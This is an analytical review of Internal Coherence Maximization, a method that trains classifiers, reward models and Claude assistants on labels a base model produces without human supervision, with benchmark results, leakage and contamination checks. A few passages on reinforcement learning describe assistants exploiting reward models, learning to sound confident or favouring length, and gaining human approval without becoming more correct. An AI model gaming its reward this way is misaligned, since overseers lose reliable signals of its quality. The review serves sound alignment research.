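Mahbub and colleagues report similar times, with one search taking four to six hours on Nvidia workstation chips. They ran a separate search for each group in each of four divisions of the data, so one survey covering 13 countries required 52 searches, or 208 to 312 hours if run one after another. They also describe repeating the search from several random starts and keeping the labels with the highest score, to guard against an unlucky start. Algorithm 1 does not include this step.

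ICM is computationally intensive, which has limited how much data researchers can test it on. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei therefore used a random sample of 2,024 moral judgements from a collection of about 1.7 million. They also sampled 1,024 scenarios for each of four kinds of moral question from a second benchmark, which has more than 130,000 scenarios.

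ICM needs this computation only to create the labels. A model fine-tuned on them can judge a new claim in a single forward pass. Wen and colleagues call ICM a form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation when running a model to get better answers. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much better the labels are than those from methods that use less.

### A shortcut for large datasets

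Data for training a commercial assistant make both problems worse, because there are many more examples and one example can take up thousands of tokens. A context window of 128,000 tokens would hold only 32 examples of 4,000 tokens each. In their blog summary, Wen and colleagues list long inputs as one of the method's two main limitations.

In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on nearly 400,000 examples but used ICM to label only 6,000 of them, or 1.5%. They trained an initial reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the result. This avoided most of the search. By the estimate of n² passes for n examples, a search over 400,000 would take more than 4,000 times as many passes as a search over 6,000.

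The shortcut makes the whole dataset depend on a small part of it. If the 6,000 labels contain a systematic error, the initial reward model can learn it and repeat it in the other 394,000. No later step revises those labels. Even 6,000 examples are far too many for one prompt, so this approach still needs a way to divide the search.

### Searching by fine-tuning

A later addition to the paper, Algorithm 3, replaces prompts with fine-tuning. The base model first labels every example zero-shot, and a simpler repair procedure, Algorithm 4, removes contradictions. Algorithm 3 then randomly divides the data into F parts, called folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. After another repair, it combines the new labels from all the folds and trains the model on them. The process can run for several rounds, with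 a new random division each time.

With 6,000 examples and five folds, each copy trains on 4,800 examples and relabels the other 1,200. Cross-validation, a standard way of testing a model on data it hasn't trained on, divides the data the same way but compares the model's predictions with trusted labels. Algorithm 3 has no trusted labels, so it replaces the current labels with the predictions.

Algorithm 3 approximates mutual predictability by leaving out a whole fold of labels at a time, so it needs only one fine-tuned model for each fold of 1,200 examples. Leaving out one label at a time would require a separate fine-tuned model for each of the 6,000 examples. Using more folds brings the method closer to the original definition, because each model trains on a larger share of the data, but it also requires more training.

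Items connected by a consistency rule always go into the same fold. Otherwise a copy might train on the label for "A is better than B" and then relabel "B is better than A". It could work out the second label from the first without judging either response, so if the first label was wrong, the second would be wrong too and would seem to confirm it.

Algorithm 4 keeps the most confident label in each connected group and sets the others to be consistent with it. Suppose the model labels "A is better than B" True with probability 0.80 and "B is better than A" True with probability 0.65. The first label stays and the second becomes False. This needs no rescoring, whereas Algorithm 2 would score the whole set under each possible combination of labels. With fine-tuning, each score would require further training.

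The simpler repair has a weakness in mathematics. If the most confident label in a group is False, the rule allows the other solutions to be either True or False, and Algorithm 4 as printed doesn't specify which to choose. Two of the other labels could also contradict each other, because the procedure checks each label only against the most confident one. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid this in their own procedure by starting from the solution the model is most confident is True.

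Wen and colleagues write that the search needs |D|/F fine-tuning runs, where |D| is the number of examples and F is the number of folds. But Algorithm 3, as printed, trains one model per fold in each round, plus one more on the combined labels. With 6,000 examples and five folds, that is six runs, while |D|/F would be 1,200. The figure in the text is probably a mistake, since |D|/F is the number of examples in each fold. Relabelling takes one forward pass per example in each round, and the passes can run in parallel. For a fixed number of folds and rounds, the computation needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

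Unlike Algorithm 1, Algorithm 3 never calculates U(D), has no temperature, and keeps all the new labels after each round, whether or not they are more coherent than the old ones. It also starts with zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, a starting point that often trapped Algorithm 1. This is less harmful here, perhaps because Algorithm 3 can change thousands of labels in one round, while Algorithm 1 changes only one or two at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt the same.

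At the end of each round, Algorithm 3 trains the model on all the labels, and as printed, the next round starts from that trained model. The copies in the second round have therefore already been trained on labels for the examples they are supposed to judge afresh. They may reproduce those labels from that training, which would make the set look more settled than it is. Starting every copy from the original base model would avoid this.

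Compared with the shortcut, the fold-based version gives every label at least one chance to be changed by a model trained on other examples. This should help with scattered errors, since a wrong label in one fold doesn't influence the first model that relabels that fold. It helps less with errors that occur throughout the dataset. If the zero-shot labels favour longer responses in every fold, each copy of the model can learn that preference from the other folds and apply it to the fold it relabels.

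## Results on truthfulness, mathematics, helpfulness and authorship

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four classification tasks. For each task, ICM labelled a training set, and those labels then served as prompt examples or fine-tuning data for a Llama 3.1 base model. They measured accuracy as the share of separate test items on which the model's verdict matched the golden label. ICM's labels were almost as useful as golden labels on three of the tasks, and more useful than human annotators' labels on the fourth, Alpaca.

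### The four tasks

The truthfulness task uses claims such as the one about rainfall in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The golden labels come from TruthfulQA, which lists several answers to each question and marks each one as correct or incorrect. The training set has 2,560 claims and the test set has 1,000. The base model has 70 billion parameters.

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. In the version Wen and colleagues used, the model judges a finished solution instead of solving the problem. Language models wrote several solutions to each problem. In one item, Arnel has ten boxes that each hold the same number of pencils. The proposed solution adds the 40 pencils Arnel shared with friends to another 10, divides the total by ten and concludes that each box held 5.

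A solution's golden label is True only if its final answer is right and its intermediate steps are sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, checked the steps against the worked solution in GSM8K, so these golden labels depend partly on that model's judgement. The task has 2,560 training items and 2,971 test items, and the base model is the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters. Shrivastava and colleagues report that each problem in the test set has one right and one wrong solution, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

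An Alpaca item contains a user's request, two responses, and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. In one item, the user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Response A is a short message saying that a puzzle is attached, while response B explains how a sudoku grid works and how to start filling it in. People could reasonably disagree about which is more helpful. The task has 2,048 training and 933 test items and uses the 70-billion-parameter model.

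The fourth task uses the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of blog posts that researchers often use to study fairness in AI. Each item pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman, and the model must decide which one a man is more likely to have written. The golden labels come from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Wen and colleagues give the sizes of the training and test sets only for the other three tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter model for the authorship task.

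Wen and colleagues compared ICM with several baselines. They prompted the base model zero-shot, using a prompt Anthropic had refined to make base models act as assistants, and also prompted commercial chat models zero-shot. In other baselines, they prompted or fine-tuned the base model with golden labels or human labels. Fine-tuning ran for three epochs.

### Accuracy on each task

The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The human figure for author gender is the annotators' own accuracy, and every other figure is for a model. A dash means that Wen and colleagues give no figure.

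| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o labels | Human labels | ICM | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | – | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K verification | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | – | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 68.0 | – |
| Author gender | about 65 | – | 77.0 | about 60 | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM came within 1.1 points of the accuracy obtained with golden labels on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a difference of 11 claims out of 1,000 on the first and about 33 solutions out of 2,971 on the second. It closed about 97% of the gap between zero-shot and golden-label accuracy on TruthfulQA and 96% on GSM8K. The figures are averages over repeated runs, which varied by up to a point, so ICM and golden labels performed about equally well.

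The results for author gender are harder to interpret. The table gives the original zero-shot figure, but Shrivastava and colleagues later measured a higher one. They also say the ICM paper has no fine-tuning results for ICM on this task, so the gender figures may come from examples in a prompt. However, Wen and colleagues describe their comparison with GPT-4o as fine-tuning on all four tasks.

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on TruthfulQA with both sizes of Llama to see whether it works better with more capable models. ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. That would make sense if ICM can only bring out what a model already knows, but two model sizes on one dataset don't establish a trend. The smaller model also came close to golden labels on GSM8K, so how well a model understands the particular task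 may matter more than its size.

ICM also beat zero-shot chat models by a large margin. Wen and colleagues consider this impressive because all three main benchmarks are popular, so chat model developers have probably optimized for them. Yet they write in their blog summary that, to their knowledge, the Llama chat model had not been trained directly on these tasks. The chat model also saw one test item at a time with no examples, while ICM adapted its model to the task with around 2,000 items. The result therefore shows that a model adapted to one task can beat a general assistant at it, but it doesn't show that unsupervised training produces a better assistant.

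### Labels from GPT-4o and from CCS

A developer could get labels from an existing chat model instead of paying annotators. Wen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They sampled ten verdicts for each training item and fine-tuned Llama on the majority verdict. GPT-4o had the advantage of extensive training on human feedback, and Wen and colleagues assume that it is also larger than Llama. Llama was still more accurate on every task when fine-tuned on ICM's labels, by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 2.7 on author gender, 2.8 on Alpaca and 9.0 on TruthfulQA.

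On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels worked about as well as human ones (65.2% compared with 65.5%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train a chat model may limit its judgement of helpfulness. Alternatively, the test labels may be so noisy that any sensible judge would score in the mid-60s.

ICM beat CCS, which looks for truth in a model's activations, by wider margins of 10 points on GSM8K, 15 on Alpaca and almost 28 on TruthfulQA. The accuracy of CCS depended heavily on which layer the activations came from. Wen and colleagues reported results from the best layer and, as in the original CCS experiments, the better of the probe's two readings. Both choices favour CCS, yet it barely beat guessing on Alpaca.

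These gaps are between two complete methods, so they don't show that mutual predictability is a better guide to truth than the CCS loss. Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe inspired by mutual predictability on a few other datasets and found that it performed about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both probes favouring a confident separation between the two groups of statements. ICM's advantage may come more from prompting and fine-tuning than from the idea behind its score.

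### Beating human labels on Alpaca

On Alpaca, a model trained on ICM's labels matched the majority vote of four people on 68.0% of test items, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from one annotator per item. ICM's labels were therefore better than single-annotator labels for training a model to predict what a group of people would prefer. This doesn't show that ICM judges helpfulness better than people do, because people also wrote the test labels.

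These percentages are easier to interpret alongside how often people agree with one another. The preference labels probably come from a dataset that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built from the Alpaca instructions in *AlpacaFarm*, although Wen and colleagues don't name it. Dubois and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They gave 34 candidates a test of 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. Even after this selection, an individual annotator agreed with the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time.

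If the Alpaca test labels are similar, 65.5% is about as well as one person would do, and 68.0% is slightly better. No model could get close to 100%, because many golden labels record only a narrow majority. Four votes can also tie, so the results could depend on how Wen and colleagues handled ties. For example, leaving out tied items would make the test easier.

A judge can beat individual annotators on such a test just by being more consistent. In the experiments by Dubois and colleagues, one version of a GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, more often than the average annotator did. They also found that a single verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for a GPT-4 judge. A person's verdict partly reflects mood and personal taste, which partly cancel out in a vote among several people.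 A model whose labels follow one stable idea of helpfulness avoids some of that noise, even if its idea is no better than the average person's.

A group's preferences can also include its biases. Dubois and colleagues found that their annotators tended to prefer longer responses. If the annotators who wrote the test labels shared this tendency, a model could gain accuracy by favouring longer responses, and the score wouldn't show how much of its agreement with the labels came from judging helpfulness.

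The gap between ICM and human labels is also small compared with the uncertainty in the test. The 2.5-point difference is about 23 of the 933 test items. The choice of test items gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, which the variation between training runs doesn't capture. Testing both models on the same items makes their difference more reliable than separate tests would, but the lead could still be noticeably smaller or larger on another sample.

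Training on majority votes would have been a stronger comparison, but Wen and colleagues couldn't include it because the training set has only one vote per item. We therefore don't know whether ICM can match careful human labelling. The result does show that ICM can replace cheap human labels on this task without losing accuracy, which is useful in itself because many projects can afford only one vote per item.

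### Author gender and skill beyond human level

The three benchmarks above test judgements that people can make, at least with time and the right references. Wen and colleagues added the task of predicting an author's gender because base models do this much better than most readers, and the answers can still be checked against the bloggers' own reports.

To measure human performance, the researchers hired five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All five judged 48 pairs of posts from the training set and 100 from the test set. They were right 60% of the time on the test pairs and 53.8% on the training pairs, while ICM reached 79.7%.

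With only 100 test pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction, which is too little to explain a gap of almost 20. The choice of annotators matters more, because five freelancers can't represent the best people could do. Specialists in writing style, or readers who had practised with feedback, might score much higher.

The human figures also appear to measure individual accuracy rather than the accuracy of the group's combined answers. Five people judging 48 pairs make 240 judgements, and 129 correct out of 240 gives 53.8%, while no whole number of correct answers out of 48 does. Combining their votes might have given better labels. If each person were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 68% of the time, which is still below ICM's accuracy. Their errors probably overlap, since readers share stereotypes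 about how men and women write, so the gain would be smaller.

Wen and colleagues also put the annotators' 48 training labels in the base model's prompt, but this did not bring out the model's full ability. This is unsurprising, since the labels were only slightly more accurate than coin flips. The result illustrates the problem ICM is designed to solve, because a developer who relied on these annotators would have concluded that the model was much worse at the task than it is. But 48 poor labels are a weak form of human supervision, and the test provides little evidence about what a larger or better set would achieve.

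The result provides some evidence that ICM can go beyond imitating human judgements. A base model can learn to guess an author's gender from the many texts that reveal who wrote them, without relying on other people's guesses, and can pick up patterns that readers miss. However, this skill consists of noticing weak statistical cues in ordinary writing, which training on text directly rewards. Finding a subtle flaw in a long mathematical argument or a large program may depend on abilities that such training develops less directly.

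### Contamination of the training data

These results would mean less if the base models had seen the benchmarks during training. TruthfulQA and GSM8K date from 2021, years before Llama 3.1, and copies of both are available online. A model that had memorised the answers could use them to recognise correct claims, so ICM would be eliciting memory instead of judgement. Comparing ICM with golden labels wouldn't reveal this, because memorised answers would help both.

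Wen and colleagues couldn't search Llama's training data, but they give four reasons to worry less about contamination:

1. The base models' zero-shot accuracy is close to guessing.
2. The tasks based on GSM8K and TruthfulQA have a different format from the originals, because the model classifies answers.
3. Earlier research found signs of serious contamination in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not in Llama. Training Qwen models with random rewards improved their benchmark scores, while Llama models showed no such improvement.
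4. ICM also worked in a separate experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, whose pretraining data did not include the data for training the assistant.

Low zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence against memorisation. ICM relies on the idea that a base model can contain knowledge that zero-shot prompting fails to bring out, and the same could be true of memorised answers. The prompt may also have lowered the scores. Shrivastava and colleagues found that it ended in a stray space, which made the Llama models predict a number next instead of a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly.

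The change of format would stop a model from repeating a memorised text, but the memory could still help. A model that remembers that the answer to the pencil problem is 5 can reject a solution that ends in 6 without following the reasoning. TruthfulQA offers even less protection, since the original dataset already sorts answers into correct and incorrect.

The comparison with Qwen is more informative because it involves Llama, the model family that Wen and colleagues used. It shows that Llama lacks one known symptom of contamination, though a model could have memorised some answers without showing it. The Claude experiment gives the most direct protection against contamination, but it concerns reward modelling, so it can't rule out memorisation in TruthfulQA or GSM8K.

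Contamination is less likely to explain the Alpaca result, because even a model trained on the requests and responses would also have to have memorised which response people preferred. The risk is greater for the author gender task. The blog posts have been public since at least 2006, and a model trained on other posts from the same blog might be able to identify the writer. The first two arguments don't cover this task.

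### Leakage on TruthfulQA

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those of golden labels and checked whether the search had used the labels by accident. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran ICM on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Shrivastava and colleagues later identified a less obvious way for golden labels to affect the search, through the consistency rule. The rule described in the paper only stops two different answers from both being labeled True, but the rule actually used required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

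Deleting the labels from the file would not necessarily have removed this information. The search uses identifiers in the datasets to determine which combinations of labels are possible. If golden labels determined those identifiers, the identifiers could have stayed in the file after the labels were deleted.

The rule in the paper would also have suited the dataset poorly, because TruthfulQA can list several correct answers to one question. Applied literally, the rule would have forced ICM to mark all but one of them False. This may be why the experiments used a different rule, though neither group gives a reason.

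Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the leak with a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all wrong. The first three are easy to reject because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is harder because it is very large and isn't a capital, so a model has to think of a bigger city, such as Istanbul, to reject it.

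Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each of the three capitals a 5% chance of being the right answer and Saint Petersburg a 70% chance. If it labels each answer separately, it gets the capitals right and Saint Petersburg wrong. The rule in the paper doesn't correct the mistake, because it allows one answer to be True. But the rule that Shrivastava and colleagues describe requires all four labels to be the same. If the four judgements are treated as independent, all False is about 3,000 times as probable as all True, so Saint Petersburg is correctly labelled False.

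A model could label all four claims correctly with even less knowledge of geography. Only one city can be the biggest, so the claims contradict one another. A prompt that labels several of them True will be implausible under the model, which can lower the mutual predictability of the all-True set. The all-False set is then chosen because the rule has already excluded every set with exactly one True.

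The leak also helps when a question has both correct and incorrect answers. The rule splits the answers into the same two groups as the golden labels, so the search only has to find which group is true. With six answers, this reduces the possible sets of labels from 64 to two, so a confident prediction on one answer can determine the labels of the other five.

This affects the training labels but not the test, where the model judges each claim separately. The reported accuracy of 90.9% is therefore a valid measure of the trained model's performance, but the labels behind it may be better than a fully unsupervised search could produce. The comparison between the two sizes of Llama has the same problem because it used the same dataset. The rules for GSM8K, Alpaca and author gender don't have this problem.

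The leak probably doesn't account for most of the improvement over zero-shot prompting, because results were only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule from the TruthfulQA search. But even a moderate effect could explain why ICM came within 1.1 points of golden labels. It could also explain part of the 9-point lead over GPT-4o, which labelled each claim without information about how the answers were grouped.

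## Reward models and chat assistants trained without preference labels

In its four classification tasks, ICM labeled existing text, but a chat assistant has to write new text, so True/False labels can't train one directly. Wen and colleagues therefore used ICM to replace the human labels behind a reward model, and then trained an assistant with that reward model. In the experiment they published in June 2025, the unsupervised assistant beat its human-supervised counterpart. The January 2026 revision of their paper reported a different experiment, in which the two performed equally well.

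### From labelled pairs to an assistant

The base model judges the claim that response A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than response B. The task and its consistency rule are the same as on Alpaca, except that the Alpaca claim doesn't include the word "honest". The finished labels mark the better response in each pair, which is the kind of label a human annotator would have provided.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to train a reward model on such pairs. The model gives each response a score r, and the two scores determine the probability that A is the better response:

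p(A is better) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

log(1 + exp(r(worse) − r(better)))

If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives A a 73% chance of being better. The loss is 0.31 if the label marks A as better and 1.31 if it marks B as better. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's, even if the label is wrong.

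The last step is reinforcement learning. In each episode, the assistant gives one response and the reward model scores it. This step can magnify errors in the labels. A classifier that wrongly favours confident-sounding answers loses some accuracy on a fixed test set, but an assistant trained on the same preference can learn to sound confident all the time.

One reader of the announcement that Wen and colleagues posted in June 2025 argued that an overconfident reward model would be prone to this kind of exploitation, because training could not steer away from responses whose high scores were doubtful. Correcting the overconfidence would require some trusted labels, so the method would no longer be fully unsupervised. Another reader replied that the serious failures come from reward models that rank bad responses above good ones, and that rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking. The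 reply seems right about the worst failures, so the main thing to measure is how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

### The Haiku experiment

For the first experiment, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data that Anthropic had used to train the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These examples already had high-quality human labels. The older Claude 3 Haiku produced the unsupervised labels, using ICM for 6,000 examples and an initial reward model for the rest. Wen and colleagues then trained one reward model on the unsupervised labels and another on the human labels so that they could compare the two directly.

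The unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised one. Wen and colleagues used each to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes. The reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, then judged the assistants' responses in pairs. The assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of the comparisons.

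The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-supervised assistant. If win rates follow the formula above, it would beat the unsupervised assistant about 88% of the time. Both experimental assistants were therefore much weaker than a commercial product, even though their preference data came from one. The experiment compares two sources of labels under a short training run, and an advantage at that stage might not last through a full run.

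The choice of reward model may also have made both assistants perform worse. Malik and colleagues found that an assistant can do much worse when its reward model comes from a different model lineage, and here a Claude 3 model supplied the rewards for a Claude 3.5 model. The mismatch affected both assistants, so it doesn't make the comparison between them unfair, but it could explain part of the performance gap between them and the released model.

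### What RewardBench measures

*RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts with one better and one worse response, and a reward model is correct on a pair when it gives the better response the higher score. Guessing would score 50%. The pairs fall into four main groups:

- Chat has ordinary requests with a clear difference in quality.
- Chat Hard has trick questions and responses that differ subtly in how well they follow the instructions.
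- Safety covers both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words.
- Reasoning pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with wrong solutions written by models.

The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, so a lead of 2.8 points is about 84 pairs if every pair counts equally. That is probably more than chance would produce, but a reward model with a better score doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models by the assistants they produced and found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results. Malik and colleagues also warn against simply choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

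Later work on images supports the same conclusion. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) replaced one reward model with another trained on labels from automatic checks. The replacement was less accurate on a preference benchmark, but using it to choose among candidate captions reduced the number of made-up details in the captions. The assistants' responses are therefore better evidence about ICM than the reward models' accuracy, if the judge of those responses is reliable.

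### More data and a stronger model

In the revised paper, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet, on either 512 or 5,000 pairs, and compared ICM's labels with production-grade human labels. The table shows the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, 512 pairs | 0.63 | 0.74 |
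| Human, 512 pairs (derived) | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| ICM, 5,000 pairs | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Human, 5,000 pairs | slightly below 0.69 | above 0.79 |

The derived figures come from comparing 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM with 512 labelled by people. Wen and colleagues report that ICM led by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. These could be percentage points or relative differences, so the table gives a range. They regard this comparison as the fair one for difficult tasks, where human labels are expensive and unlabelled data are plentiful.

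With the same number of pairs, ICM's advantage over human labels depends on the model. Haiku did better with ICM's labels at both 512 and 5,000 pairs. Sonnet did about equally well with either kind of label at 512 pairs, and better with human labels at 5,000. So for Sonnet, most of ICM's lead over 512 human labels comes from having almost ten times as many pairs.

The human labels helped most on two difficult parts of the test, Chat Hard and Math-debiased. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on both. Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Wen and colleagues explain that a model can learn something new from good outside labels, but an unsupervised method can't take it beyond what it already knows.

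ICM's accuracy rose with the stronger model, but the benefit of 5,000 human labels rose more, which complicates the idea that ICM becomes more useful as models improve. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the relevant tasks. RewardBench can't test that prediction, because people could tell which response in each pair was better.

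### The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant

For the second assistant experiment, Wen and colleagues used 5,000 preference pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet. They had developed the fold-based version of ICM for data of this kind. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes, more than 12 times as many as in the first experiment. They compared the two assistants by scoring their responses to the RewardBench prompts with the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model in the same family.

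The two assistants had about the same average score, but the unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. An annotator who checks a calculation or runs a program can correct a mistake that the base model would consistently make.

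This weakness may matter less in practice, because developers can often reward an assistant for reaching a known answer to a mathematics problem, or for writing code that passes tests, without training a reward model. They have no such check for whether advice is helpful or a refusal is appropriate. A developer could use automatic checks for mathematics and code and an unsupervised reward model for conversation, although neither experiment tested this combination.

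The unsupervised assistant also learned faster. On the Chat and Chat Hard prompts, the other assistant needed 2.5 times as many episodes to reach the same score. One possible reason is that the model's own labels follow a pattern that is easy for it to learn, while human labels also contain disagreements between annotators. But rewarding a simple feature that raises the judge's scores, such as length, would speed up learning too, so the learning speed can't distinguish between these explanations.

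### From "outperforms" to "matches"

The first version of the paper reported that both the reward model and the assistant outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The revision reports that the assistant matches its counterpart on average. The blog summary by Wen and colleagues still makes the original claim, so it presents the method more favourably than the current paper does.

The revision doesn't show that the first result was wrong, because almost everything changed between the two experiments:

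| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Base of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference data | nearly 400,000 examples | 5,000 pairs |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reward model | Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| Unsupervised assistant against human-supervised | won 60% of comparisons | equal on average |

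The outcomes most likely differ because of the model's strength, since ICM's reward models also lost their lead over human supervision when Sonnet replaced Haiku. But the longer training or the new judge could also have removed the earlier advantage, and only an experiment that changed one of these factors at a time could identify the cause.

The second experiment better indicates what a developer could expect now, because it used a stronger model and trained it for longer. In that experiment, an assistant trained on labels from its own base model did as well overall, by the judge's scores, as one trained on labels that Anthropic had paid for.

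In the revision, with Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, human labels produced the more accurate reward model, but the two assistants performed equally well.

### A reward model as judge

Both experiments used another reward model as the judge. This made it easy to compare many responses, but it means neither experiment measured what people thought of the assistants.

A production reward model was presumably trained on human preferences similar to those used for the human-supervised assistant. If so, any resulting bias should favour that assistant, which makes the unsupervised assistant's results more impressive. There may also be a bias towards the unsupervised assistant, because ICM's labels came from Claude base models and the judges were built from Claude models too. If these models favour similar kinds of response, an assistant trained on Claude's labels would benefit.

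The judge may also share the blind spots of the people whose preferences it learned. In 2024 experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training raised human approval while correctness barely changed. A reward model that imitates human approval could likewise approve of incorrect answers from either assistant. The scores for mathematics and code are therefore also uncertain, because a program can score highly and still not work.

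ICM is meant for cases where people can't judge the answers, which is where a judge trained on human preferences is least reliable. The experiments can show that unsupervised labels produce an assistant about as good as human labels do, by a standard derived from human preferences. To show that the assistant is better where people's judgement fails, researchers would need tasks whose answers they can verify another way, as they did with the bloggers' reported gender.

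### The human input that remains

Wen and colleagues say their first experiment aimed to train an assistant without any human preferences or supervision labels. The labels in the unsupervised reward model's training data did not come from people, but people still shaped the result in several ways.

The developers wrote the task description, which uses the words "helpful, harmless, and honest" to specify which of many possible differences between two responses should count. The model relies on its own interpretation of those words, so developers have little control over how it balances them when they conflict. For example, if a user asks for dangerous information, the most helpful response may not be the most harmless one, and the description doesn't specify which criterion takes priority.

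People also chose the constraints, including the simple rule for comparisons that one response in a pair must be better than the other, which rules out a tie.

The largest human contribution may be in the data. Anthropic had collected the requests and responses to train a commercial assistant, so they presumably covered the situations its developers cared about. If earlier assistants wrote the responses, those assistants had probably been trained on human feedback, so the unsupervised reward model would be scoring responses that human supervision had already improved. A developer with only a base model would have to produce suitable pairs some other way, and neither experiment tested how well ICM works on such pairs.

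Finally, ICM removes human labels from training, but checking whether the training worked still requires them or some other reliable standard. RewardBench depends on human decisions about which responses are better, and so do the production reward models that scored the assistants. Without a trusted standard, Wen and colleagues couldn't have known that the assistant was weaker at mathematics and code.

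### Later uses of the method

Alizadeh and colleagues followed the first experiment's procedure with an open Mistral model. ICM labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 moral judgements, and the final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, slightly less than one trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, however, the unsupervised assistant won 71.7% of comparisons with the human-supervised one.

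A less accurate reward model can produce a better assistant, but a lead this large needs an explanation. The result depends heavily on the judge, which the account of the experiment doesn't identify. If the unsupervised reward model scored the responses, for example, it would favour the assistant trained to score highly on it. The study shows that other researchers can run the whole procedure on an open model, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting assistant gives better moral answers.

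Another variation uses ICM's labels to train the assistant without a reward model. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does this with direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the preferred and rejected responses. It reports better results than human-supervised methods, but no research group appears to have confirmed this.

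*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives a reason for caution about production data. In the study, teams of AI agents invented ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. One successful method used the base model's own preferences to estimate which of the supervisor's labels were wrong. When the researchers tried it with Claude 4 Sonnet on production helpfulness data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels.

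The method was not ICM, and the researchers suspect they failed to elicit the model's judgement. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, with no reasoning first. But the fold-based version of ICM also starts with zero-shot labels from the base model, and if those labels are close to random on production data, the later rounds of training have little signal to learn from. The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant's success suggests that its labels did contain a usable signal, so the two findings may reflect different data or different prompts.

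*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes earlier work that trained a text reward model on web pages without preference labels. The training treated the real continuation of a passage as the better response and continuations from other passages as worse. Unlike internal coherence maximization, this method doesn't search for coherent labels. But it teaches the model which text belongs together, and a continuation that fits can still be unhelpful or false.

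Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2025, appears to be the most capable model for which anyone has published an ICM-trained assistant. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the much stronger models of 2026, so it is unknown whether human labels still have the advantage they had with Sonnet.

### Adding a written constitution

Wen and colleagues propose replacing the three adjectives with a constitution, because the adjectives give developers little control over an assistant. This builds on constitutional AI, an Anthropic method from 2022 in which a model judges responses by written principles. The June 2025 announcement mentioned combining ICM with constitutional AI only as something that might eventually help align superhuman models. The revised paper proposes that people write the constitution, ICM labels which of two responses follows it more accurately, and developers use those labels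 to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People then check whether the model has interpreted the constitution as they intended, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

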